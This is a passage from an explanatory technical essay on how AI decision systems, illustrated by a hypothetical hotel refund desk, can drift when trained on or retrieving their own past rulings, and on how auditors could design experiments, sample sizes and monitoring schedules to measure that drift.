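Putting two answers into the same equations gives a different picture. If *p* is the chance of approval and *c* the strength of exploration, the log-odds of approval change at the rate:

$$(2p-1)\,\big(2p(1-p) - c\big)$$

The term 2*p*(1 − *p*) is never more than one half, so if *c* is above one half, the second bracket is always negative and the desk returns to an even split from any starting point. If *c* is below one half, the desk moves away from an even split. One half is the only boundary, so under this reward a desk that only approves or denies is no harder to return to an even split than to keep there.

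Release wouldn't restore the desk's earlier judgement, however, because this kind of exploration pulls toward an even split, which may be far from the policy's answer. Hwang and Hwang also prove that when each problem trains separately, exploration that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order of probability. It can therefore keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the majority. Without enough exploration, the answer that leads at the start almost always wins.

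#### What happened in real models

Hwang and Hwang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without exploration, 66% to 79% of the problems that had started undecided collapsed within 200 steps, meaning that one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. A bonus for rare answers, set slightly above the strength the theory required, cut that share to between 0% and 2%.

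The training software divides each group's rewards by their spread, and the bonus worked only when the researchers added it before this division. When they added it afterwards at the same strength, 62% to 77% of the problems were left collapsed. A company could therefore have this safeguard switched on and get almost no protection from it.

The bonus prevented collapse but gave up most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. A single attempt was right 35.4% of the time before training, 48.1% after training without the bonus, and 36.5% after training with it. The gain without the bonus fits the idealised sharpening example well, because half of the leading answers were right and a model that became certain of them would score 50%. But at least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0% of the problems with the bonus and 56.1% without it, so collapse had removed correct answers that a human reviewer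 might otherwise have picked out.

The evidence on release is more limited. In multiple-choice tests with the agreement reward, the researchers slowly strengthened exploration in four runs, and the collapsed model was released at or very near the predicted strength. When they held the strength constant, release happened somewhat earlier. They also released collapsed models in a small artificial network. They didn't try release on mathematics problems with free-form answers, or test whether a released model recovers the accuracy it had before the collapse.

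### How wrong majorities can be corrected

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that majority training can do more than strengthen an answer that already leads, contrary to what the theory so far suggests. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority answers for 26 steps of 256 problems each, then tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training data.

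Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the test problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). To estimate how often a majority changes by chance when a model answers again, the researchers split one model's samples into two halves and compared them. Only 7.3% of the majorities that were wrong in one half were right in the other. Training also turned 3 of the 68 correct majorities wrong, fewer than expected from chance alone.

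The sample is small, and the uncertainty range for the 19.7% figure is about 11% to 29%. Even so, the result is hard to explain if training only sharpens each answer separately. The model never trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from training on other problems.

#### Why other problems outvote a wrong label

Each training step adds up the adjustments from all the problems in the batch and applies the total to the shared weights. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own adjustment.

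The study also examined 76 problems in the first training batch whose majority label was wrong. The combined adjustment still made the true answer more likely on 82% of them. A wrong label on one problem had little effect compared with what the model learned from the others, such as how to set out an equation or check a sum.

Training a model on its own majority answers works only if the wrong labels don't all push the weights in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 problems moves the weights one unit toward better reasoning, and 36 of them also have wrong labels that each add an error of five units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and amount to about 5 × √36, or 30 units, against 100 units of useful change. If they all point in the same direction, they add up to 180 units, which is more than the useful change.

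Unrelated errors grow with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful part grows in proportion to the number. A larger batch therefore reduces the relative effect of unrelated errors but not of shared ones. Wilson and colleagues found that, in five models from two families, the errors from majority labels were about as unrelated as those from a random reward.

They confirmed the difference by deliberately corrupting the true rewards. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the expected adjustment still pointed in the right direction, with an agreement of about 1, where 1 is perfect. When they flipped the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, agreement fell to 0.29. When they flipped about 30% by that rule, the adjustment pointed slightly away from the right direction.

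#### How long the correction lasts

Wilson and colleagues' results make it harder to argue that a model trained on its own majority answers must entrench its mistakes, but they don't show that the benefit continues. Their model had trained on 5,120 problems by step 20, counting repeats, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differed, but early correction and later collapse could easily be parts of the same process.

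If the errors in successive steps were unrelated, their total should grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, it grew slightly faster than that, though much more slowly than the useful change. This is a small sign that part of the error is shared between steps and accumulates. That part is negligible over nine steps but might matter over nine hundred, and the run was too short to tell.

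Training on true answers also raised accuracy much more than training on majority answers. On the full set of 500 test problems, majority accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels.

Frozen labels looked worse here than in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. At step 20, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model, but they produced only 63% of the useful change that true answers would have produced, compared with 98% for the current model's labels. The two findings are compatible because one concerns a single step and the other a whole run. But developers face an awkward choice, because the current model's labels teach it more but also create a feedback loop.

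### Rulings without an answer key

All five studies tested their methods on tasks whose answers could be checked independently, mainly mathematics but also multiple-choice questions and programming. None trained a model on contested rulings. They also used small open models, most with eight billion parameters or fewer. Other researchers may have studied such rulings, but these experiments can't show how majority training would affect a refund desk.

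The most important unknown is whether a desk's errors would cancel out. Mistaken rulings may have much more in common than mistakes in mathematics, which can take many forms, such as swapped digits or a lost minus sign. If a model reads "minor inconvenience" too broadly, it will wrongly deny refunds for short showers, lukewarm pools and unreliable Wi-Fi, and training on those labels will reinforce the same misreading. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when errors are shared in this way, and they give widespread misconceptions as an example.

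This training could correct errors at a desk too. If the model handles most clear requests correctly, training on its answers to them might teach it to check the list of advertised amenities, which could improve its ruling on the hot water. It would take an experiment to find out which effect is stronger, and the result could differ between policies.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-ended tasks may have several valid outcomes, and that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. A policy dispute can have both problems. When the written rules don't decide a close call, there may be no fact that makes the majority answer wrong, so it is unclear what correcting it would mean.

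This also makes early stopping a weaker safeguard. Shafayat and colleagues could tell that collapse was approaching because they had correct answers to a small set of problems. A desk could check its model against a panel's rulings instead, but the panel will agree mostly on clear requests. That check would soon catch a model that began approving everything, but it would never catch one that still decided clear requests correctly while its decisions on close calls became fixed in one direction.

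## How cumulative drift could be measured

Xiong and colleagues came close to measuring cumulative drift when they compared an agent's own stored driving paths with corrected ones. Driving tasks have right answers, which borderline refund requests often lack. A similar test could still work for rulings if a panel of people decided the same requests and their decisions served as the reference standard.

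### Identical desks with different stores

Suppose an auditor sets up three copies of the refund desk with the same model and policy. Each starts with the same 500 staff rulings and receives the same 50 requests every working day in the same order. The copies differ only in what enters the store.

| Desk | What enters the store after each request |
|---|---|
| Frozen (A) | Nothing |
| Self-fed (B) | The request with the desk's own ruling |
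| Panel-fed (C) | The request with the panel's ruling |

The auditor periodically gives each desk the same probe cases, each in a fresh conversation, and stores none of the answers. When Wang and colleagues tested their agents on separate tasks, they froze the retrieval data and the deletion scores as well as the stored records. A refund desk needs the same precaution. Otherwise, software that deletes rarely used cases might keep a case only because a probe had retrieved it.

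The difference between the self-fed and frozen desks (B minus A) measures how far the desk has moved because it stores its own work. Part of that difference may come from the facts of the added cases, since unlabelled facts alone shifted decisions in every Claude and GPT model that Yao and colleagues tested. The panel-fed desk (C) stores the same facts, so B minus C measures only the effect of storing the desk's rulings instead of the panel's.

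B minus C, the self-fed desk's approval rate minus the panel-fed desk's, can mislead without the frozen desk for comparison. Suppose the frozen and self-fed desks both approve 50% of the probes and the panel-fed desk approves 62%. B minus C is then −12 points because the self-fed desk missed a correction that the panel's rulings would have provided, not because it drifted.

A clear gap between the self-fed and frozen desks could appear even if drift doesn't accumulate, because the model's rulings might lean toward denial from the start and the store might pass that lean on only once. A fourth copy, the relay desk, would test this by storing the frozen desk's rulings, which come from the same model but haven't been influenced by any of its earlier rulings. If the self-fed desk moves further than the relay desk, the extra movement must come from rulings that earlier rulings had already changed.

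### Luck, order and recovery

The auditor needs many runs of the self-fed desk, because a few early rulings may determine the result of any one run. Even if the desks were identical, chance would produce a standard deviation of five percentage points between runs with 100 answers each to evenly balanced probes. If the self-fed runs have a standard deviation of 12 points, path dependence contributes a standard deviation of about 11 points, since √(12² − 5²) ≈ 11. That would be a large effect on guests even if the average approval rate hadn't changed.

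Runs that receive the same requests in the same order can differ only because early rulings came out differently. If the auditor then shuffles the requests separately for each run, any additional variation between runs comes from the order. Random shuffling measures the effect of order in ordinary use, but a professional host could choose which disputes to send first. The auditor should therefore also test deliberate orders, such as putting all the strongest claims in the first week.

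To test recovery, the auditor erases everything the self-fed desk has added, leaving only the 500 staff rulings. A desk that only looks up old cases should immediately match the frozen desk again, because its weights never changed. If it doesn't, something other than the stored rulings must have changed, such as a file of notes or the model itself.

The auditor learns more by restarting the desk after erasing its past decisions. If 20 restarted runs all move toward approval, the cause is probably the model, the policy or the mix of requests. If some move toward approval and others toward denial, the original movement was largely due to chance. If the agent writes lessons, the auditor should erase the lessons and the raw records in separate tests, because the agent may recreate a deleted lesson from records it made while following that lesson.

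### The same test for a model in training

For self-consistency training, the auditor uses checkpoints instead of stores. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so the auditor can run the probe cases on the model as it was after 100, 200 or 300 training steps. The original model serves as the frozen desk. The self-fed version trains on its own majority answers, with new labels each round, while the panel-fed version trains for the same number of steps on the panel's answers to the same requests. A relay version trains on labels the original model gave before training began.

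Training on one type of request can change how a model decides others, so the probes should include types that don't appear in the training data. They should also include obvious approvals and denials. A model that has learned to approve everything would fail on the denials, even if its answers to close calls looked reasonable.

To measure how hard the drift is to reverse, the auditor can continue training the drifted model on the panel's answers and count the steps it takes to return. Restoring an old checkpoint doesn't measure this, because it removes the effects of later training automatically. Hwang and Hwang's results on collapse suggest that reversing the drift may take a stronger intervention than preventing it would have.

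### Forecasting drift from one-step tests

Running a desk for thousands of rulings is slow, so it would help to predict the result from tests of single rulings. The earlier model of the refund desk needs three numbers: the approval rate without precedents *q*, the feedback weight *w* and the constant bias *b*. If *p*(1) is the approval rate when every precedent is an approval and *p*(0) the rate when every precedent is a denial, then:

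$$w = p(1) - p(0), \qquad b = p(0) - (1-w)\,q$$

Yao and colleagues' results for DeepSeek are enough for a worked example. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests without precedents. Averaged over both sets of past cases, it approved 58.4% when all the labels were APPROVE and 19.3% when all were DENY. The feedback weight is the difference between these last two rates, 0.391. The bias is 0.193 − (1 − 0.391) × 0.515, or about −12 points. The formula subtracts those 12 points whatever the labels are, even though precedents all marked APPROVE raise approval above the rate without precedents. The resting-point formula gives a long-run approval rate of 31.6%.

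The table applies the same numbers to the desks after 90 working days. By then, each growing store holds 5,000 cases, including the original 500, and I assume staff approved half of those.

| Desk | Forecast approval rate |
|---|---|
| No precedents at all | 51.5% |
| Frozen | 38.8% |
| Relay | 34.9% |
| Self-fed | 33.4% |

An auditor who compared the self-fed desk only with a desk without precedents would find approval 18 points lower, but just 1.5 points come from feedback between the desk's own rulings. Thirteen points appear on the first day, before the desk has stored any rulings. Storing the model's rulings lowers approval by another four points, even if none of those rulings affects the next.

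These figures illustrate the method and don't predict what a real desk would do. The near-copies in the experiment were mostly clear cases, while a working desk would also store close calls. The weight also depends heavily on retrieval. Yao and colleagues found a weight of 0.25 when a search couldn't return near-copies and 0.71 when it could. With the same bias, those weights give long-run approval rates of 35% and 10%, respectively. An auditor would need to measure all three numbers with the desk's own search software and cases.

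The formula also assumes that mixed precedents have a proportional effect. If the desk retrieves three cases at a time, the auditor can check this by measuring its approval rate after zero, one, two and three approvals. Call these rates *f*<sub>0</sub> to *f*<sub>3</sub>. If retrieval picks cases at random from a large store with a share *s* of approvals, the overall rate is:

$$p(s) = f_0(1-s)^3 + 3f_1s(1-s)^2 + 3f_2s^2(1-s) + f_3s^3$$

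The desk settles where *p*(*s*) equals *s*, as before. The next table compares two invented desks that both have a feedback weight of 0.8.

| Approvals among the three cases | Proportional desk | Majority-leaning desk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 37% | 20% |
| Two | 63% | 80% |
| Three | 90% | 90% |
| Long-run approval rate | 50% | 28% or 72% |

The auditor should write the forecast down before starting the closed-loop test, then compare it with the approval rate throughout the test, not only at the end. If the two disagree, the auditor can use the stored searches to see which cases the desk retrieved for each request, and check whether the one-step results for those cases predict its ruling. If they do, the forecast probably failed because it assumed the wrong mix of retrieved cases. Otherwise, the model responds to precedents differently in use than it did in the short tests.

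### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the frozen desk approves 50% of the probes, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift with a 5% risk of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates sample sizes with a standard approximation for two proportions:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

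The 1.96 comes from the chosen risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the chosen chance of detection. With approval rates of 50% and 55%, *n* is just under 1,600 answers per desk.

That calculation treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same self-fed run share a store. If a run happens to become lenient early on, all its answers will tend to be lenient. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how ignoring such groups gives the wrong margin of error. In the extreme case where all answers in a group agree perfectly, the group counts as a single observation.

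*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction, the design effect. If each run supplies *m* answers and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same run, the auditor multiplies the required number of answers by:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 100 answers per run and a correlation of 0.05 between answers in the same run, the design effect is 5.95, so the self-fed desk needs about 9,500 answers, or 96 runs. Asking more questions in each run helps little.

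| Answers per run | Design effect | Total answers | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.95 | 3,120 | 156 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 9,520 | 96 |
| 500 | 25.95 | 41,520 | 84 |

Even with unlimited answers per run, the auditor would need about 80 runs. Using only a few very long runs also risks too many false alarms. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups (here, runs) for the standard correction to work well. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should raise false alarms 5% of the time raise them 8% to 12% of the time.

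The correlation measures path dependence. A value of 0.05 means that the runs' underlying approval rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points, because √(0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11. The correlation could be much higher or lower at a real desk. If a desk only copied its past rulings and started with one approval and one denial, the correlation would eventually reach one third, and the test would need 544 runs. If the same desk started with 500 evenly split staff rulings, the correlation would be about 0.002, and 20 runs would be enough.

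A small pilot is therefore worth running before the auditor settles on a number. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tested AI models on editing large program files, had 13 repetitions per task and design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. Those imply correlations from about 0.12 to 0.95, well above the 0.05 assumed here. Repeated edits of one file may well resemble each other more than answers from one refund desk do, but the comparison shows that a guessed correlation could be far off.

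The other desks take less work to test, at about 1,600 answers each. The frozen desk never changes, so the auditor can give it the probes without running it through any requests, and its answers aren't correlated through a changing store. The panel-fed store depends only on the panel's rulings, so it is identical in every run that uses the same order. The 96 self-fed runs require 432,000 rulings over 90 working days, plus the probes.

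Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. In the forecast, 1.5 points of drift came from feedback, and detecting them would take about 18,000 independent answers from each of the self-fed and relay desks. A test designed to find five points of total drift could easily miss the part that accumulates.

Failing to find a shift also doesn't show that there was none. To support a claim that a desk has drifted by less than five points, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible range for the shift lies entirely within five points of zero. If there is no drift, about 1,700 independent answers per desk give an 80% chance of passing.

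### Tracing faulty lessons

For agents that write lessons, tracing provenance seems to offer a more direct measure of accumulation. The auditor can compare how often new lessons turn out faulty when they descend from faulty lessons and when they don't. Wang and colleagues made this comparison, but their second group included lessons with unclassified ancestors, so not all of its lessons were known to have good ancestry. They also counted an ancestor if the agent had seen it while producing a record, whether or not it affected what the agent did.

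Task difficulty can produce a large gap even when lessons have no effect on each other. Suppose half of all lessons concern hard tasks and half concern easy ones, and new lessons concern the same type of task as their ancestors. Because agents fail more often on hard tasks, the auditor flags 60% of the lessons about hard tasks and 10% of those about easy ones. Flagged lessons then mostly concern hard tasks, and so do their descendants. As a result, the auditor flags 53% of the lessons with a flagged ancestor and 25% of the others, a gap of about 27 points.

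To test whether an earlier decision caused later drift, an experiment has to change that decision and keep everything else the same. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for individual memories by restoring an agent to its state just before an action. One copy continues with the original memory, and the other with a version that keeps the harmless facts but removes the suspect instruction. They repeat each pair several times because agents don't always act the same way. The method is slow because every suspect memory needs its own replay of all the steps that follow.

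An auditor could use such replays to measure whether faulty lessons multiply. At the refund desk, one copy would keep the note to approve every first-day hot-water complaint, and the other would get a note that only mentions when the guest complained. Both would process the next 200 requests and write new lessons, and a panel would judge which were faulty. If the first copy wrote 3.0 faulty lessons on average and the second wrote 2.2, the original note would have caused an average of 0.8 additional faulty lessons over that period. The auditor would have to keep the new lessons out of retrieval during the comparison, or the count would also include faulty lessons that the new lessons had caused.

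### Existing measures of stability

*Agent Drift* proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures into a score from 0 to 1 (perfect stability). The measures include the similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, the choice of tools, agreement between agents, the length of answers and how often a person has to step in. The agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index signals drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

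The evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows. The score fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 later, which the paper interprets as a sign of positive feedback. But a simulation's assumptions can produce such an acceleration, so it isn't evidence that working agents behave this way. The paper's limitations section refers to data from financial services and 18-month observation windows, although its methods section describes all the workflows as simulated.

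The index also isn't well suited to drift through precedent. No single measure has a weight above 10%, so even if one fell from perfect stability to zero, the score would still be at least 0.90. If the rest stayed perfect, at least three of the 12 would have to fall to zero to bring the score below 0.75. A refund desk could start deciding every hot-water request differently while using the same tools and writing answers of the same length. Using the first 20 interactions as the baseline would make any early run of lucky approvals part of the standard.

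*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests measuring how far an agent's memory has moved from a trusted reference record by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval software uses to compare texts. This might detect a summary that has lost important facts. It could easily mislead for a store of rulings, because changing APPROVE to DENY alters one word in a long entry and may measure as less drift than a harmless rewording that alters dozens.

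The test by Dabas and colleagues has a better control for the effect of a given memory. It subtracts the results with neutral memories, which removes the effect of simply having something in memory, much as the frozen desk removes the effect of having staff rulings on file. But the test measures only one step, so its result could be used in a forecast but couldn't replace the closed-loop test.

### Item order and changes by the provider

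Chatbots may appear to drift even when they can't consult their earlier judgments. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to judge the same 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms twice a day for 30 days. Every run began in a new temporary chat, so precedent can't explain any changes in the scores.

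Two runs on the same day used the same item order, and their scores for the presidential actions differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Scores from consecutive days, when the order changed, differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral's. Vasilyev attributes most of the first increase to item order, because one more day of news could hardly change a judgment of actions taken months or years earlier. The design can't fully separate the effects of item order and news, since the order changed every day.

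Most of the apparent drift in Mistral's scores came from a single step on day 15, when the company moved the account to a new version of its chat service. The average size of the scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5 and stayed there. Averaging over pairs of days made this sudden change look like steady drift. The average difference rose from 0.67 points for runs one day apart to about 1.0 for runs 25 days apart, largely because days further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the step.

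Other changes were temporary. On five days in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. It scored 8% of the actions as zero at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with 0.2% to 2.5% on other days. Neither the interface nor the model's answers about itself showed any sign of the change.

The frozen desk can help an auditor catch such changes. Its store stays the same, so a sustained change in its approval rate must come from the model, the software around it or how the auditor asks the questions. Testing all the desks in the same hours keeps the comparison fair, but an update may still change the feedback weight, so if the frozen desk's approval rate suddenly changes, it is safer to repeat the one-step tests and treat the later rulings as a new experiment.

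A provider's changes can also make an old measurement of the feedback weight unreliable. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed fixed while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent identical prompts to GPT-4.1 under the same dated model name in September 2025 and again a year later. The nine measured effects, taken together, had changed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005).

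The preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. A repeat five weeks after the second audit gave 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs was probably too small to explain the fall. But under a stricter analysis that treated each founder name as one unit, no single effect had clearly changed. The result is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence that any particular effect did. Facchini also can't tell whether the provider replaced the model or changed how it served the model.

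The other three models from the 2025 audit were no longer available in the same way a year later, and providers' notice periods for changes ranged from zero to six months. The direction of the education effect held up better, with founders from elite universities receiving more money in all 16 runs across five providers. An audit of a refund desk might likewise find that small models keep following recorded decisions from version to version, but to different degrees. An old audit would then still identify the risk, but its forecast of the effect's size would be out of date.

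An auditor can avoid unannounced changes by running an open model on their own computers, although the results may not apply to the model the company uses. If only the provider can run the model, the auditor can at least save the version name returned with each answer and finish the test quickly. Facchini collected 194,400 answers in two days in October 2026, and at that pace the 432,000 rulings for ninety simulated working days would take four or five days. The runs could proceed in parallel, but each desk would have to finish one ruling before starting the next.

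### What a desk's own record can't show

A company might prefer to look for drift in the records it already keeps, without running any other desks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that such records can't always certify that a system has kept to its goal. Their argument has two premises:

1. Two possible runs leave exactly the same internal record, but the system has drifted from its goal in one and not in the other.
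2. The monitor bases its verdict only on that record and the system's fixed settings.

The monitor receives the same information about both runs, so it must give the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. The conclusion follows almost immediately, so the argument depends on whether the first premise is true of a particular system. Li and colleagues accept that this has to be shown for each system.

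A refund desk's records plausibly can't show whether its decisions have moved toward or away from the company's standard. Imagine two companies with the same written policy and identical records, in which the desk's approval rate for complaints about short showers has risen from 50% to 95%. Managers at the first company meant "minor inconvenience" to include getting only ten minutes of hot water, but managers at the second did not. The first desk has therefore moved away from its standard, and the second has moved toward it. The records don't distinguish the two desks, but a panel's answers to the probe cases would. If those answers had been in the records from the beginning, the records would show the difference for those requests.

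An ordinary log may also fail to show whether precedent caused a desk's rulings. Suppose a desk has approved 20 hot-water requests in a row. A desk that ignores precedent and approves 90% of such requests would do this about 12% of the time. A desk that starts with one approval and one denial, and copies a randomly chosen past ruling each time, would do it about 5% of the time. The log alone is therefore only weak evidence for one explanation over the other. An auditor with access to the model can resolve this more easily, by giving it the same requests with no stored precedents.

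The argument rules out a guarantee of being right about every possible run, but a monitor can still detect unusual changes, and an auditor with reliable labels for a sample of cases can estimate how often the monitor misses drift. The argument also doesn't show that the outside information must come from a person each time. Li and colleagues' stronger claim, that human judgment can't be removed, rests on their assumption that people or institutions set the goal. Once people have set the standard, software can do much of the checking.

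Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. They construct a system that changes its goal if a given computer program ever stops, so predicting its behaviour would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. An auditor can still test a desk over the next 90 days, but the result rules out a general guarantee about the indefinite future, so checks have to continue while the desk is running.

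They suggest a rule for how often to check. If each decision is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones since the last check were correct, and the whole stretch should be correct with probability at least τ, the longest allowed stretch is:

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With 99% accuracy per decision and a target of 50%, the limit is 68 decisions, or less than a day and a half at the refund desk. The rule applies only to requests with a correct answer, so it can't set the interval for close calls that the policy leaves open. It also assumes that accuracy never falls below *p* between checks. If a check leaves earlier mistakes in the desk's records, later rulings may become less accurate, and an interval based on the desk's first week would then be too long.
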